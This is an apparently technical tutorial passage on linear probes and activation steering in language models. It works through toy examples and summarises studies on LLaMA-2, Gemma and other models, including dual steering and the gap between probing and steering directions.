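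Other shapes cause different difficulties for linear probes. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for numbers in arithmetic problems and a set of concentric rings for token positions in an older kind of network. If a spiral rises steadily along its axis, a linear probe along that axis can read the size of the number and misses only the periodic part. With concentric rings, the value depends on the distance from the centre. Any flat boundary that has the whole inner ring on one side also has part of the outer ring on that side, so a linear probe makes errors even when the rings are completely separate.

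## Testing a direction by changing the representation

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether a direction also controls a concept, researchers change the representation and look at the output.

By the softmax formula, adding a vector $v$ to the last-layer representation changes the log-odds of a word pair with difference $\delta_i$ by $v\cdot\delta_i$. If the pairs are parallel, so that $\delta_i=\alpha_i\bar\gamma_W$, this change equals $\alpha_i\,v\cdot\bar\gamma_W$. Any edit that raises the score along the unembedding direction therefore raises the log-odds of every such pair.

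A trained probe has no such guarantee. In the confounded example, the probe for French had weights (2, 1), while the unembedding direction was (1, 0). Adding (0, 2) to a representation raises the probe's score by 2, which can easily change its prediction from "English" to "French". But this addition doesn't change the log-odds of any English–French word pair, because these depend only on the first coordinate.

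### What a steering direction has to do

The obvious vector to add is the unembedding direction itself. It raises the log-odds of its own concept, but it can change other concepts too. Take the earlier coordinates in which gender has the unembedding direction (1, 0) and language has (1, 1), and start from the context (2, −1):

| Vector added | Result | Log-odds of female | Log-odds of French |
|---|---|---|---|
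| None | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (3, −2) | 3 | 1 |

Only (1, −1) changes gender alone. Park and colleagues define such directions using pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context should make female words more likely without affecting any causally separable concept. If the final representations of all such pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector $\bar\lambda_W$, that vector is the concept's steering direction, which they call the "embedding representation".

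Their Lemma 2.4 gives two conditions that it must meet:

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. Between the two contexts, the log-odds of a gender pair change by a positive multiple of $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W$, and those of a language pair by a positive multiple of $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z$. The first change has to be positive and the second zero. Conversely, if $\bar\gamma_W$ and the directions of $d-1$ concepts separable from it form a basis of the space, only one direction satisfies both conditions.

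Theorem 2.5 concerns what happens when you add $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to any final representation. For a pair that differs in $Z$, the log-odds become

$$\alpha\,(\lambda+c\,\bar\lambda_W)\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=\alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_Z$$

so they don't depend on $c$. For a pair that differs in $W$, they increase steadily with $c$.

In practice, it is hard to find contexts that differ in gender and nothing else, and nobody has a list of 4,095 separable concepts for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues therefore use the causal inner product $u^\top Mv$. As noted earlier, the vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ has the dot products that the lemma requires. With their estimate $M=\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, this gives

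$$\bar\lambda_W=\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$$

This estimate depends on a free choice of the diagonal matrix $D$. For the concepts in the basis, a different choice would change only the lengths of the steering vectors, so the freedom that made cosines hard to interpret is not a problem here.

Using this vector can also be justified without the independence assumption. Among all vectors $v$ with $v\cdot\bar\gamma_W=1$, the one proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ has the smallest $v^\top\Sigma v$, which is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the changes that $v$ makes to the logits. The vector therefore raises the concept's score while disturbing the other logits as little as possible by this measure, although the measure weights every token equally, however implausible the token is in the context.

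### Turning "king" into "queen"

Park and colleagues tested the estimate on LLaMA-2 7B. They had ChatGPT-4 write contexts that "king" should complete, and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word, including "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary". They then added $c\,\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma$ to each context's representation for several concepts, with strengths $c$ from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

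As predicted, the male⇒female vector raised the first and left the second about constant. The capitalisation vector raised the second and left the first about constant, and the French⇒Spanish vector didn't change either much.

The fifteen contexts provide less evidence than they seem to, because the change in log-odds is the same in all of them. It equals $c$ times the dot product of the steering vector with the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". The whole comparison therefore depends on a few dot products that one could compute without running the model. If "queen" and "king" were among the 11 pairs used to estimate the gender direction, part of the increase also results from how the direction was estimated.

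The constant log-odds of "King" against "king" are more informative. Steering towards female lowers the logit of "king" relative to unrelated words. If the vector for "King" contained nothing about gender, steering would also raise the logit of "King" relative to that of "king". It doesn't, which suggests that the vectors for both words contain about the same amount of the gender direction.

What does depend on the context is which word becomes the most likely of all. Park and colleagues show three examples for the male⇒female vector:

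| Context | c = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

In the last context, "queen" ranks fifth at strength 0.2 and second at 0.3 and 0.4, but never first. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2.5, which compares "queen" only with its partner "king". Park and colleagues count "her" among the words that reflect the concept, but after "usually a" the token is more likely the start of "hereditary". "Her" already ranked fourth before steering, and the vector probably raised it because the same token is also a pronoun.

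In the second context, the most likely token changes from "king" briefly to "em" and then to "queen". Park and colleagues read "em" as the start of "emperor", but it could also begin "empress", so it need not express either gender.

### Fixed log-odds, changing probabilities

A neutral word can gain probability even if steering leaves its logit alone. Consider a toy model with the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "king", (0, 1) for "queen" and (0, 0) for "ruler". The context has the final representation (1, −4), and we add multiples of (−1, 1), the difference between "queen" and "king":

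| Amount added | Final representation | king | queen | ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −4) | 0.727 | 0.005 | 0.268 |
| 2.5 | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.691 |
| 5 | (−4, 1) | 0.005 | 0.727 | 0.268 |

Halfway through the change, "king" has lost most of its probability and "queen" hasn't gained enough to replace it, so "ruler" rises to 69%. If the model also contained "monarch" with the same vector as "ruler", the log-odds between the two words would stay at zero while both probabilities rose and fell. The estimate $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ points in the same direction in this model, so it has the same problem.

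This happens under any softmax. If you add $cv$ to the final representation, the probability of a token $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dc}\log P(y)=v\cdot\gamma(y)-E[v\cdot\gamma(Y)]$$

where the average is over the model's current next-word probabilities. This average rises with $c$, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $v\cdot\gamma(y)$. A token becomes more likely while its own value is above the average and less likely once the average has overtaken it. Only the tokens with the highest value of all keep rising.

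Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a similar rule for a simplified model steered with mean differences. They add that the probabilities of off-target words peak at lower steering strengths than those of target words. They saw the same rise and fall in real language models steered at intermediate layers. They say their theory disagrees slightly with Theorem 2.5 because the probability of an off-target concept can change. But both results can be true, because the quantity that stays constant in the theorem is the log-odds within pairs, while they measure the probabilities of groups of words.

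### Dual steering

Park and colleagues, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, attribute part of the problem to using probe weights as a displacement, even though weights and displacements transform differently when the coordinates change. They call the usual method *Euclidean steering*, because adding a probe's weights $\beta$ to $\lambda$ is only justified if the geometry is Euclidean.

Their alternative uses a second set of coordinates for the same next-word distribution, the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors:

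$$\phi(\lambda)=\sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,\gamma(y)$$

*Dual steering* adds the probe's weights to these dual coordinates:

$$\phi(\lambda_t)=\phi(\lambda_0)+t\beta$$

In the toy model, $\phi$ is the pair of probabilities for "king" and "queen", so it starts at (0.727, 0.005). Adding multiples of (−1, 1) moves probability from "king" to "queen". When the two words are equally likely, each has probability 0.366 and "ruler" still has 0.268. The corresponding $\lambda$ is about (0.31, 0.31), which isn't on the straight line that Euclidean steering follows.

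The first part of Theorem 3.1 is about which representation with a given probe score $\beta\cdot\lambda=c$ changes the model's predictions the least, as measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\lambda_0}\,\|\,P_\lambda)$. The gradient of this divergence is $\phi(\lambda)-\phi(\lambda_0)$. At a minimum within the flat surface $\beta\cdot\lambda=c$, the gradient must be perpendicular to the surface and hence parallel to $\beta$. Such a minimum, if it exists, therefore lies on the path of dual steering. This part requires no assumptions about the concept.

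The second part says that dual steering also disturbs off-target concepts the least, and it needs two assumptions. One is that the probe is exact, so that all representations with the same score give the concept the same probability. The other is that the output is *concept-factorizable*, which means that one can write the probabilities of the words in pair $i$ as

$$P(y_i^1)=p\,z_i,\qquad P(y_i^0)=(1-p)\,z_i$$

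with the same $p$ for every pair. Here $z_i$ is the total probability of the pair, for instance of "father" and "mother" together. The $z_i$ and the probabilities of the neutral words form the off-target distribution, which ideal steering would leave alone.

Under these assumptions, the KL divergence splits into a concept part and an off-target part. The concept part is the pairs' total initial probability times the divergence between the old and new values of $p$. Fixing the probe score fixes $p$ and therefore the concept part, so minimizing the total divergence also minimizes the off-target part.

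Dividing the two formulas shows that the second assumption requires the odds within every pair to be $p/(1-p)$, so all pairs must have the same log-odds. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this condition is equivalent to factorization. Parallel differences don't guarantee equal log-odds. In the earlier four-word model, the pairs were exactly parallel, but their log-odds were 1 and 0.5, so no single $p$ fits both.

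Verb number probably comes closer to this condition than gender does. A singular subject such as "she" favours "runs" over "run" and "eats" over "eat" for the same grammatical reason. But a context can easily affect "king" versus "queen" without affecting "actor" versus "actress", since evidence about a monarch's gender need not be evidence about an actor's.

In practice, Park and colleagues follow the dual path in small steps $\Delta\lambda$ that satisfy

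$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta\lambda=\varepsilon\beta$$

This looks like the earlier formula $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, but the covariance now weights each token by its current probability. Steering therefore avoids disturbing words that are plausible in this context, and the direction changes as the token probabilities change.

The equation often has no solution. For example, if the model assigns meaningful probability only to "father" and "uncle", their covariance contains no information about the difference between "father" and "mother". Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, 0.005 in the experiments, makes the equation solvable. The first steps then mostly spread probability over more words, until the concept's words are probable enough to steer.

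### The experiments on Gemma-3-4B

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B with three verb concepts and English⇒French, using the more than 300 token pairs described earlier. They took 10,000 texts from C4, a collection of web pages, and computed the final representations of the first 256 tokens of each. They counted a context as expressing a concept value if the model's three most likely next tokens all belonged to that side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They then split these contexts into a training set and a test set.

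They computed two probes from the training contexts, one as the mean difference between the two classes in $\lambda$ and the other as the mean difference in $\phi$. For each probe, they steered the test contexts of the base class with both methods until the target words had 99.99% of the pairs' total probability.

To see what else changed, they used three off-target measures:

1. The total probability of all the pairs, which should stay constant.
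2. The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering.
3. The change in the ranking of off-target outcomes. Each outcome contributes the change in one divided by its rank, weighted by its original probability.

Halfway through Euclidean steering in the toy model, the pair's total probability has dropped from 0.73 to 0.31, the KL divergence is 0.38 and the ranking measure is 0.5. With dual steering, the total stays at 0.73 and the other two measures are zero.

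On Gemma, dual steering preserved the off-target distribution better by all three measures, with every probe tested. In one example, the text ends with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the target is the third-person verb form. Partway through, Euclidean steering gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering also worked on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text with images. Euclidean steering from cat to dog temporarily made a picture containing both animals the best match.

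The advantage of dual steering depended on the probe. Euclidean steering with the mean difference in $\lambda$ kept the total probability of the pairs fairly constant for several concepts and had a low KL divergence, although the rankings could still shift a lot. This makes sense because a mean difference in $\lambda$ is a displacement, so it is the right kind of object to add to $\lambda$. The starting contexts also gave the pairs a high probability, which may have helped. The experiments didn't include the 2024 steering vector $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, so they don't show how much dual steering improves on it.

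### When the probe score no longer matches the output

As probes, both mean differences separated the test contexts of the two classes well. But the dually steered states typically had lower concept log-odds than real contexts with the same probe score, so the score overestimated how far steering had changed the output.

This contradicts the assumption that all representations with the same score give the concept the same probability. The second part of Theorem 3.1 therefore doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison with Euclidean steering is still valid because it matched the two methods by the probability of the target words, not by the probe's score. But the theorem can't fully explain why dual steering did better.

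A likely reason for the mismatch is that dual steering makes the smallest change in the output that reaches a given score. If the probe gives weight to something that hardly affects the output, changing that raises the score with the least effect on the output.

In an extreme toy case, the log-odds of French equal the first coordinate of $\lambda$, and the second coordinate has no effect on the output. Real English contexts lie near (−2, −2) and French ones near (2, 2), so the mean difference points along (1, 1) and separates the languages perfectly. The probe's score is the sum of the coordinates, which is about 4 for French contexts. Moving a state from (−2, −2) to (−2, 6) raises its score to 4, so the probe classifies it as French. But the log-odds are still −2, compared with 2 for a real French context, because only the second coordinate changed.

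The small multiple of the identity matrix doesn't prevent this. With the paper's value of 0.005 and two equally likely words, the first step would go 51 times as far along the useless coordinate as along the useful one.

More test data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, because the two coordinates always vary together in real texts. High accuracy on held-out contexts shows that the score correlates with the concept in similar contexts, but steering can produce representations unlike those of any such context. This risk should be greater for methods that optimize the score more strongly. Someone who steers until a probe classifies the representation as French can't use the same probe to show that the steering worked, and has to check the output probabilities or the generated text instead.

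The unembedding direction in this example is (1, 0), and it gives the steered state the correct score of −2. But when the pairs are only roughly parallel, steering could still raise the average direction's score more than the log-odds of a particular pair.

### Steering at earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform an edit before it reaches the softmax. Wang and colleagues extend dual steering to this case by approximating these layers with their Jacobian $J$, the matrix that says how a small change in the earlier state $h$ changes $\lambda$. The step $\Delta h$ then solves

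$$\big(J^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,J\big)\,\Delta h=\varepsilon J^\top\beta$$

again with a small correction that makes the matrix invertible. They compared this with other steering methods on three verb concepts, at an equal change in the concept's probability. On GPT-2 Small, the off-target KL divergence of the other methods was higher by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5, and at the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models by 1.8 to 3.6. The advantage was far from uniform. Steering with a simple mean difference did better in about 30% of cases. The method also takes $\beta$ from a mean-difference probe, so it inherits that probe's errors.

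Most researchers steer earlier layers with a trained probe or a mean difference and add it directly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best one for changing it. They used the directions

$$(S+rI)^{-1}d$$

where $d$ is the mean difference and $S$ the covariance within the classes. A small $r$ gives a probe that corrects for correlated noise, and a very large $r$ gives the mean difference. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

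For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. However, directions closer to the mean difference steered the models most strongly. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

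However, the mean difference isn't always better for steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a 2026 preprint, reports that a mean difference separated questions about real and invented entities perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of the intended effect. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the mean difference again separated the classes best, but it raised the measure of steering success only from 0.132 to 0.156. The average of four trained probes, one for each kind of conflict between instructions, raised it to 0.530.

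In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) offer a partial explanation based on four models and 50 concepts. Small changes to a state strongly affect the output only along a few dozen directions, which vary with the context. Directions from linear probes often lie largely outside this set. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to the directions that affect the output, the median steering effect rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3%.
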